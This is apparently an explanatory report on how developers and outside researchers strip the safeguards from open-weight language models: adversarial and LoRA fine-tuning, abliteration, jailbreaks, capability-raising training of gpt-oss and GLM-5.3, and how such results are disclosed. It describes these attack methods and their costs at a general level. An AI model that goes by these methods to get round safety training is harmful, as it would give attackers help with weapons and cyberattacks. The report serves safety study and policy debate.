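# How developers of open-weight AI models publish attacks on their own models

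## Open weights, their safeguards, and how the safeguards come off

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training until the model gives useful output. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The weights of a closed model such as Claude stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model only through an interface that the developer controls.

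Open models are now close behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two groups on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

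Developers usually add safeguards to a model before release to stop it from giving harmful help. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek and a few smaller laboratories have tested how an attacker could remove the safeguards from their own open models, and have published at least part of what they found. Publishing these findings is awkward for a company because it can help attackers as well as warn the public, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

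### Which safeguards survive a download

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The training changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy refuses much as the original did until somebody changes it. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks the knowledge rather than refusing to share it. Downloaded copies lack that knowledge too.

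A service-level filter runs on the provider's own servers, so it does not cover copies of the model that people download. It is often a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think it worthwhile to release such filters alongside the weights, but point out that anyone with the model can trivially switch them off. The provider of a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules of use, but none of these protections work on a copy that runs on somebody else's machine.

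The remaining safeguards are those the developer has put into the weights. Data filtering seems the more durable of the two methods because it leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock, but the evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues review research in which filtering greatly reduced what some models knew about biological risks but had little effect in one attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They think filtering lasts when developers remove a whole field of science, but not when developers target a narrow topic or a habit such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows how well it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago worries that a model trained without dangerous material may not know enough to recognize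 when someone is using it for harm.

Some developers try to build in tamper resistance, so that an attacker must work harder to remove a safeguard. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make this burdensome.

### How the safeguards fail

An attacker can train the model further until it stops refusing, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. This requires suitable data, computing power and some skill, but often little of each. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, which describes software it released for measuring the problem, the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI calls the necessary fine-tuning "minimal" in many cases. Users can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally when they train it for another purpose.

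A quicker method, commonly called abliteration, disables the part of the model responsible for refusing by directly changing the weights or the signals that pass between them as the model runs. Journalists at the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried in May 2026, did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware. The tool's creator told them he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Until late 2025, abliteration required a working knowledge of how such models function internally.

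Jailbreaking leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user words or disguises a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. This takes little besides time and persistence. It also works on closed models, but there the provider can notice and block it, and the user has to succeed again with each new request. Someone who has altered the weights has a model that complies from then on, and can share it with others.

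Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a test of GLM-5.3, a leading open model, on 29 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and "safeguarded" presumably includes the filters on Anthropic's own servers, so the comparison is partly between two ways of offering a model. Even without the comparison, the success rates against GLM-5.3 are high. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once Anthropic's researchers had removed its restrictions, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

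Removing the safeguards from a large model costs relatively little. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a post on a Dutch technology blog, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. AI laboratories have spent millions of dollars building such safeguards.

### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Removing a model's refusals gives it no new knowledge. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails, which limit how much of that help it does give. The two are often confused in public discussion. A model with little knowledge of pathogens will answer questions about them once its guardrails are removed, but the answers will be poor.

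Researchers remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do when it doesn't refuse. They make a helpful-only version, which complies with every request, and test it on dangerous questions. FAR.AI calls the difference between the safeguarded model and the helpful-only version the safety gap. In its tests on Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap often widened as the models got larger, which makes sense because larger models have more capabilities for refusals to conceal.

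Later training can also add dangerous abilities to a model, as Z.ai's own models show. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every improvement to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. Anthropic then gave both models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. By Vonk's account, GLM-5.2 succeeded at none and GLM-5.3 at 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability.

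Z.ai is a well-equipped laboratory, and an attacker who wanted a similar gain would need some of the same resources: practice tasks, a way to score them, and far more computing power than removing refusals takes. The few people who have all of these can start from open weights and skip the most expensive part of the work.

A developer who removes a model's refusals and then tests it learns what almost anyone could get from the model soon after release. To learn what a determined and well-funded group could get, the developer must also train the model towards harm. A reassuring result from the first test is no evidence about the result of the second. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to remove any safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 and found that the safeguards Z.ai had shipped allowed the model to help build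 cyberattacks without modification.

### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with the company's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could delete its own page there, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

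Releasing a corrected version of an open model doesn't remove the old one. A provider can replace a closed model for every user at once, but users of an open model have to download the corrected version themselves, and the people most interested in the old version's weakness have the least reason to switch. Licences seldom prevent copying. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

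Altered versions spread through their own supply chain. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the company 10a Labs, traced it on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Some users strip the refusals from a model, and mostly different users compress the result so that it runs on a laptop and repost it under their own accounts. Each stripped model led to an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. One of the busiest repackaging accounts, which had posted 936 of these models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's collection period, but Garcia and colleagues report that copies of its models continue to circulate. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found the same maker offering another stripped GLM-5.3 there.

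Takedowns still have some effect. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it, and a model with several hundred billion parameters is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. Repackaging is also concentrated. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data, so a hosting site could make stripped models harder to find by acting against a few accounts. This would reduce the supply of new copies but leave existing ones in place. People disagree about whether that changes a researcher's duties when reporting a flaw.

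### How common altered models are

Most changes to open models are for ordinary purposes, such as handling a language, a profession or a company's documents, and allowing this is much of the reason for releasing weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, attributes 21% of them to fine-tuned models and 16% to models given a further round of general training. Models altered to remove safeguards are a small but growing part of these downloads.

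Nobody has an exact count of models stripped of their safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 as uncensored. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The 10a Labs team, covering a later period, counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models that carried one of the usual labels in July 2026. These counts cannot be read as a trend, because each used a different definition and search method. The 10a Labs figures also depend on a single pass by an AI classifier. No human checked its results, and the team did not measure its error rate.

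The upward trend is less doubtful. 10a Labs counted about 89 original stripped models published per month before November 2025, when a free tool reduced stripping a model to a single command, and about 338 per month afterwards. The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, but these are his own figures and he has an interest in their being large.

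It is harder to see what people do with the models, because the original developers "have no idea how they're being used", according to the US public radio station WYSU (2026). Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 public applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. Their classifier marked 25% of these as openly malicious, for example tools for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could be used for harmless or malicious purposes. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, when it became easy to install such a model on an ordinary computer, some months before the surge in stripped models. Ease of installation therefore seems to affect use more than the number of models available.

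Companies now sell access to uncensored models, so customers don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. On 31 August 2026, about two weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and within days of the weights coming out, the Palo Alto start-up Abliteration began selling access to a version of the model without most of the refusals. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm (Wright, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, 2026). Customers need no hardware or technical skill because they can use the model through a web browser (SC Media, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*). In October the company added a cheaper product built on a DeepSeek model (Wright, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, 2026). Venice.ai, a larger service that also resells mainstream models, paid the maker of a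 well-known uncensored family to produce a model for it, and hobbyists have since repackaged that model 73 times.

A co-founder of Abliteration justified the company's service to the news site TechCrunch by saying that defenders must be able to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Many users also complain that mainstream models refuse harmless questions about security or biology. But TechCrunch got the company's model to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. It is hard to see why a defender would need help growing a pathogen from a service open to the public.

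### Marginal and absolute risk

When developers decide whether to release a model, they often reason that one more model stripped of its safeguards may matter little because such models are already widely available. Whether this argument holds depends on which of two quantities they mean.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. CAISI compared Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with GLM-5.2, the open model most capable at hacking as of June 2026, and found Kimi K3 better. The marginal risk of Kimi K3 is whatever an attacker can do with it that they could not do with GLM-5.2 or any other available tool.

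Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses, regardless of what else is available. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. This result is evidence about absolute risk because it doesn't depend on what other models can do.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of the same 410 attempts, so GLM-5.3 appears to add no risk when compared with the best model in existence. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and GLM-5.3 added a great deal for an attacker without access to it. Another weakness of marginal risk as a standard is that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can greatly raise absolute risk without any developer having to report a large marginal risk.

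### What to ask of each case

A developer's published attack on its own model can be anything from a serious check on a release to a paragraph of reassurance. One way to tell is to look at when the developer ran the test. If the test comes before the weights are released, the developer can still respond to a bad result by changing the model or by delaying or cancelling the release. After that, the result can only inform users and shape the next model.

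Reports also differ in how much the developer discloses. A report may give only a success rate, or it may add the cost, the method, the training data, or even the altered weights. More detail makes the result easier for outsiders to check and, at some point, easier for attackers to repeat, so a developer may leave details out for safety or just because the omission suits it. The missing details can help show which reason is more likely. A success rate or a comparison with other models gives an attacker very little, so safety is a weak reason to withhold either.

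The last question, what the result changed, is usually the hardest to answer because developers rarely state beforehand what finding would make them hold a model back. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example. The company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access, as Axios reported. It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. The testing came early enough to affect the release, which Z.ai did delay. But a month after the weights came out, Anthropic's researchers could still get past the safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple methods, so any strengthening done in those two weeks was not enough to stop them.

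## Llama 2: outside researchers test what Meta's report left out

In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2, then the most capable open-weight model. People could download a plain version without safety training, or Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to hold a conversation and decline harmful requests. According to Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, tried to get harmful answers out of the models, and Meta used what they found to train the models further. For the smallest model, the number of successful attacks a tester could write in an hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal".

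These testers attacked the model by sending it prompts. Anyone with the weights can also retrain it, a possibility Meta's report does not discuss. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) pointed out this omission in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* and tried retraining the model themselves. Lermen had no affiliation at the time, and the other two worked at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI.

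### Undoing the safety training for under $200

The team fine-tuned the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They spent less than $200 on preparing the training data and renting a single graphics processor.

Lermen and colleagues then tested the largest model on 783 harmful questions. The original version refused 95% of them, and the altered version refused five questions. On an older set of 520 harmful instructions, the altered version again refused five. The team first counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases. This can miss some refusals, so a person also read the altered model's answers to the 783 questions. A simple jailbreak of the original models was much less thorough than fine-tuning, as those models still refused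 between 35% and 55% of the time.

The altered 70-billion-parameter model scored one percentage point higher than the original on each of two standard multiple-choice tests of general ability. The attack may still have made the model's written answers worse, because researchers later found with Llama 3 that fine-tuning of this kind can do so without affecting multiple-choice scores.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledged that the models available at the time could do only limited harm, even without refusals. Meta had also released the base version of Llama 2, and other people had already built uncensored models from it, so fine-tuning the chat version was not the only way to get an unrestricted model. The experiment mattered mainly as a test of refusal training. A team led by Yang reached similar results on smaller models at about the same time.

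### What Lermen and colleagues held back

A 2023 forum post with almost the same title as the paper gives the fullest account of what the team chose to publish. It distinguishes the risk that somebody might misuse the team's altered models from the risk that somebody might copy the work and misuse the result.

To prevent direct misuse, the team shared the altered weights with nobody outside the research group and took standard precautions against theft. They thought the remaining risk was low, partly on the marginal-risk argument that uncensored Llama 2 models were already in circulation. Those models refused slightly more often than the team's own but still answered most of the harmful prompts the team tried.

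Lermen and colleagues withheld the training data and the exact method to make copying harder. They published the general technique, the cost, the refusal rates and a selection of the altered model's answers, some of them very unpleasant. They believed that the basic concept, the cost and the results were enough to make the point, but admitted that publishing these might still inspire imitators. They offered their 783 test questions on request.

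Some readers of the post thought even this was too much. One had found the same weakness but kept quiet, thinking it wrong to publicise a safety problem without a solution. The post's author replied that somebody had to show that LoRA fine-tuning could undo safety training before anyone would work on safety training that could withstand it. Another reader doubted that the attack mattered much, since a person could often get the same help from a closed chatbot by inventing an innocent reason for asking. A third wanted the team to release more, because safety researchers needed better test questions than the existing public set.

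Withholding the details did not keep the attack rare for long. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) describes how Palisade Research repeated it on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. Removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 of computing time with standard methods, and about 30 minutes with newer ones. The real drop from $200 is smaller, because Volkov reused training data that Palisade already had. Volkov also kept that data private, but outsiders did not need it, since someone else had published a good unrestricted version of the same model within 20 days of its release.

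### How the gap grows with size

None of this work measured how much dangerous knowledge the models would reveal if they stopped refusing. FAR.AI studied this in July 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, with versions of the same models stripped of their safeguards.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge and willingness separately. To test knowledge, they used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The smallest model got about 55% right and the largest about 85%, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the safeguards made little difference to these scores. To test willingness, they counted how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests. Most of the original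 models complied less than 5% of the time, while those with their safeguards removed complied up to 95% of the time.

Multiplying the two figures gives what Dombrowski and colleagues call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = share of questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

The safety gap is then the stripped model's score minus the original's. At 95% compliance, the smallest model's knowledge would give it a score of about 0.52, and the largest model's would give it about 0.81. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because they refused nearly everything. The exception was Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, which complied much more often than the others.

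A developer who tests only the model it plans to release would therefore measure a low level of danger that barely changes with size, and could conclude that bigger models are no more dangerous than small ones, even though the danger does rise with size in versions stripped of their safeguards.

The score is only a rough guide. It combines answers to two sets of questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. A model that can pick the right answer from four may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, but two families are too few to establish a general rule.

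Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Abliteration caused almost no loss, but the team could not try it on the largest model.

### A public toolkit and an "evil twin"

FAR.AI published much more than Lermen and colleagues had. Its toolkit is free to download and contains working code for fine-tuning and abliteration, along with training data and tests for comparing a model before and after it is modified. But the toolkit's 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking come without answers. Dombrowski and colleagues also decided against building a more realistic test, with expert answers to dangerous questions, partly because releasing one could be a security risk.

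In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI says it wanted to push developers towards stronger safeguards. It cites research on image recognition, where a standard set of attacks gave people building defences a benchmark. A shared toolkit also makes it harder for a developer to say that testing a model with its safeguards removed is too much trouble.

At the time of the Llama 2 experiment in 2023, few people had removed the safeguards from a large chat model, and a published recipe would have saved imitators real work. By 2025 both of FAR.AI's methods were already in the research literature, so its code revealed no new method, although it did combine them and make them easier to use. It is hard to say how much that helped attackers. The surge in models stripped of their safeguards came several months later and followed the release of a different, simpler tool. Publishing the code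 clearly benefits research, because other people can run the same test on a new model. Nobody could do that with what was published about the Llama 2 experiment.

In another paper that month, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), the organisation combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks. The resulting versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied fully with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Those models were closed, but their owners let customers fine-tune them through a paid service. Newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. *Jailbreak-Tuning* advises companies and policymakers that, until someone finds safeguards that resist tampering, they should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also the release of its "evil twin", an equally capable model that complies with harmful requests.

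Taken literally, this means ignoring refusals when judging whether the risk of deliberate misuse makes a model unsafe to release. That seems right for open weights, because removing refusals costs so little. It is a little too strong for closed models, since a provider can screen the training data customers submit or withdraw the fine-tuning service. Refusals still protect ordinary users who never alter the model, so the work of Meta's 350 testers was worth doing for them.

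### What Meta could no longer change

Lermen and colleagues published their finding in October 2023, three months after Llama 2 came out. By then, according to their post, the ten highest-ranked open models on Hugging Face were all derived from Llama 2 70B. Meta could use the finding for its next model but had no way to withdraw Llama 2.

An earlier test might not have stopped the release. Meta also released the base model, which suggests that it was not relying on refusals to make Llama 2 safe enough to publish. It could have argued, perhaps correctly, that even a fully compliant Llama 2 could not provide enough information to be dangerous. But supporting that argument would have required results from a fully compliant model, and Meta published none. It published refusal rates, and outside researchers only later tested how durable those refusals were.

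Outsiders also have fewer resources. FAR.AI's measurements came about a year after Meta released its 405-billion-parameter model. The team's eight processors were not enough to run the standard toolkit's attacks on the model, so the team wrote separate code and used a compressed copy. Meta, which had the resources to train the model, could have run the same tests before releasing it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss.

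### Meta's practice since

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to Lermen and colleagues, who mention no attempt to warn the company before publishing. In their post, they asked Meta to reconsider releasing powerful models at all, writing that "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." In the revised paper, they make the milder request that developers assess the risks of fine-tuning before deciding to release weights.

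There is little sign that Meta did this for the later Llama models. In 2025 the company adopted a Frontier AI Framework, a policy on which risks should stop a release. But Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed its public reports that July and found that Meta said it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without giving its methods or results. As far as they knew, Meta had run those tests with the safeguards still in place.

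In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark but, unlike with Llama, did not release the weights (Fortune, 2026). It also updated its framework and promised regular safety reports that would include where its evaluations fell short. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, covers topics including catastrophic risks and resistance to jailbreaks.

Meta returned to open weights in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer. The same day, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned in an essay against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". On this view, withholding weights is also dangerous, and testing one model's safeguards cannot measure that danger.

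Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in October that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Keeping such technology closed is part of what Lermen and colleagues had asked for, though nothing suggests that their work was the reason.

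Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement does not mention any attempt to remove that training. If the additional training is ordinary refusal training, it will not help much against fine-tuning. Meta put detailed results in the documentation that accompanies the weights. People had already started downloading the model, but Meta had only promised a full evaluation report "soon".

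## OpenAI fine-tunes gpt-oss for harm before releasing it

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking, then tested how dangerous they had become. Meta published no comparable tests for Llama 2. OpenAI had earlier advised the US government that anyone assessing an open release should test the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. OpenAI repeated this advice in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document released with the weights.

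Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, give the fullest account of the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They criticise the usual practice of testing only how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts. They call their own method malicious fine-tuning, another name for adversarial fine-tuning. They used it on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

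### A launch postponed for safety tests

OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2, and it was under pressure to release another. In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the release of gpt-oss as clearly a response to this competition.

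Altman first postponed the release in June, according to Phillips in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. In July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", or retired, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

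OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three and a half weeks later. Altman did not name the extra tests or say whether an earlier result had worried the company. The fine-tuning study includes two rival models released only in July, so OpenAI did at least part of it during those weeks.

### What OpenAI wanted to know

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether it advanced the frontier in biology and hacking. They also asked how much someone could raise its scores after the release, and how easily.

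In the model card, OpenAI phrases the two questions more like a test for release. The first, about absolute risk, is whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making a known biological threat. The framework also covers models that could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss specifically for this, because it was not close to High in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

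### The assumed attacker

The study assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. OpenAI acted as this attacker, using its own best training methods.

Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on Llama 2, so this attacker is far stronger, and a reassuring result against it is more convincing. But the budget is surprisingly close to the cost of training the model. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts that at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices, and adds that the real cost lies in collecting the data and working out how to train. An attacker with several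 million dollars might therefore be able to pay for such a run, and would mainly lack the knowledge to make it work. A rival laboratory or a large state programme has both the money and the knowledge. The study leaves such groups out, but they also have less need of gpt-oss.

### Two kinds of training

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. Earlier results on Llama 2 and other open models were similar.

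In the second kind of training, OpenAI tried to add to the model's abilities. It trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises. Earlier tests of open models had mostly left out this step, although a determined group would probably try it. Wallace and colleagues point out that someone could also do it innocently, by teaching the model ordinary science or security skills that are also useful for harm.

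### Biology: close to o3

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, a helpful-only version of its closed model o3, and three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used four tests of its own, made up mostly of harmless questions about skills that a weapon-maker would also need.

| What the test covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
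|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
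| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the experts' score.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser, and less came from the specialist training. Wallace and colleagues aimed some of this training at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where the model was furthest behind the experts, but it still fell short of them. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not help. The seven-figure budget is therefore less important than it sounds, because removing refusals is cheap and anyone can connect a model to a browser.

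SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model remained below o3 on this wider set "in overall reliability and depth". This comparison is more useful because long tasks are closer to what an attacker would need, but OpenAI gives no numbers for it.

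Besides training gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. To see whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, after removing o4-mini's refusals. gpt-oss did no worse at biology. The comparison is better evidence about the halving than about the filter, which OpenAI had reused from an earlier model. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the biology data back, but they concede that retraining on the filtered documents, which they did not try, might raise the scores further.

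### Hacking: little to gain

OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. In a cyber range, it must plan and carry out a whole attack on an emulated network.

gpt-oss never refused any of these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and left it below o3. The model card puts the difference from o3 at 3 percentage points. On the five cyber ranges every model scored 0% without help, o3 included.

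Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the model's score, and none added more than four points. Most of its failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. It had access to a browser but did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful only 4% of the time. Since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on long practical tasks, more hacking practice could do little to fix these habits.

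An attacker can also just let the model try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need with this formula:

share of challenges solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *α* reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. *α* is 1 when attempts are independent and smaller when the model keeps making the same mistake, in which case each retry helps less. A hypothetical model with a 10% chance per attempt would need 14 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, and about 170 if *α* were 0.5.

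OpenAI fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results on professional challenges, a method it calls naive, and estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. The model card mentions only 16 runs per challenge, so the estimate probably extrapolates far beyond the data.

Wallace and colleagues think having to make 367 attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, where every failure risks discovery. But a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own machines could make that many. It could run gpt-oss-120b on a single high-end processor, with no provider to notice the failures.

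The low scores soon became outdated. About a year later, Anthropic found that the open model GLM-5.3 could sometimes build a complete attack on a known browser flaw. Developers work on failures of general competence, such as poor timing and giving up early, with each new model anyway.

### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the release. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's best methods.

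The argument for release has two parts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3 overall, so it was also below High. Other open models were already near gpt-oss in biology, so releasing it would add little to what attackers had. Both parts depend on the fine-tuned model being close to the most harmful version an attacker could produce.

OpenAI's fine-tuning may not have shown the worst that gpt-oss could do. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and their tools basic. For instance, they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their "worst case" is the worst that a capable team managed in the time available, whereas an attacker has no deadline and can return to the same weights years later with better methods. The lack of progress in hacking is some evidence that the team was near a limit there.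 In biology, where scores rose substantially, it is harder to know how much further they could have risen.

### Whether o3 was a safe yardstick

The comparison with o3 is informative only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below High. Outsiders could not confirm this, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which a model counts as High. It told METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology, but did not share them. METR also noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. OpenAI's judgement therefore seems to have depended heavily on one kind of laboratory skill, though o3 also scored below experts on the newer test with unpublished procedures.

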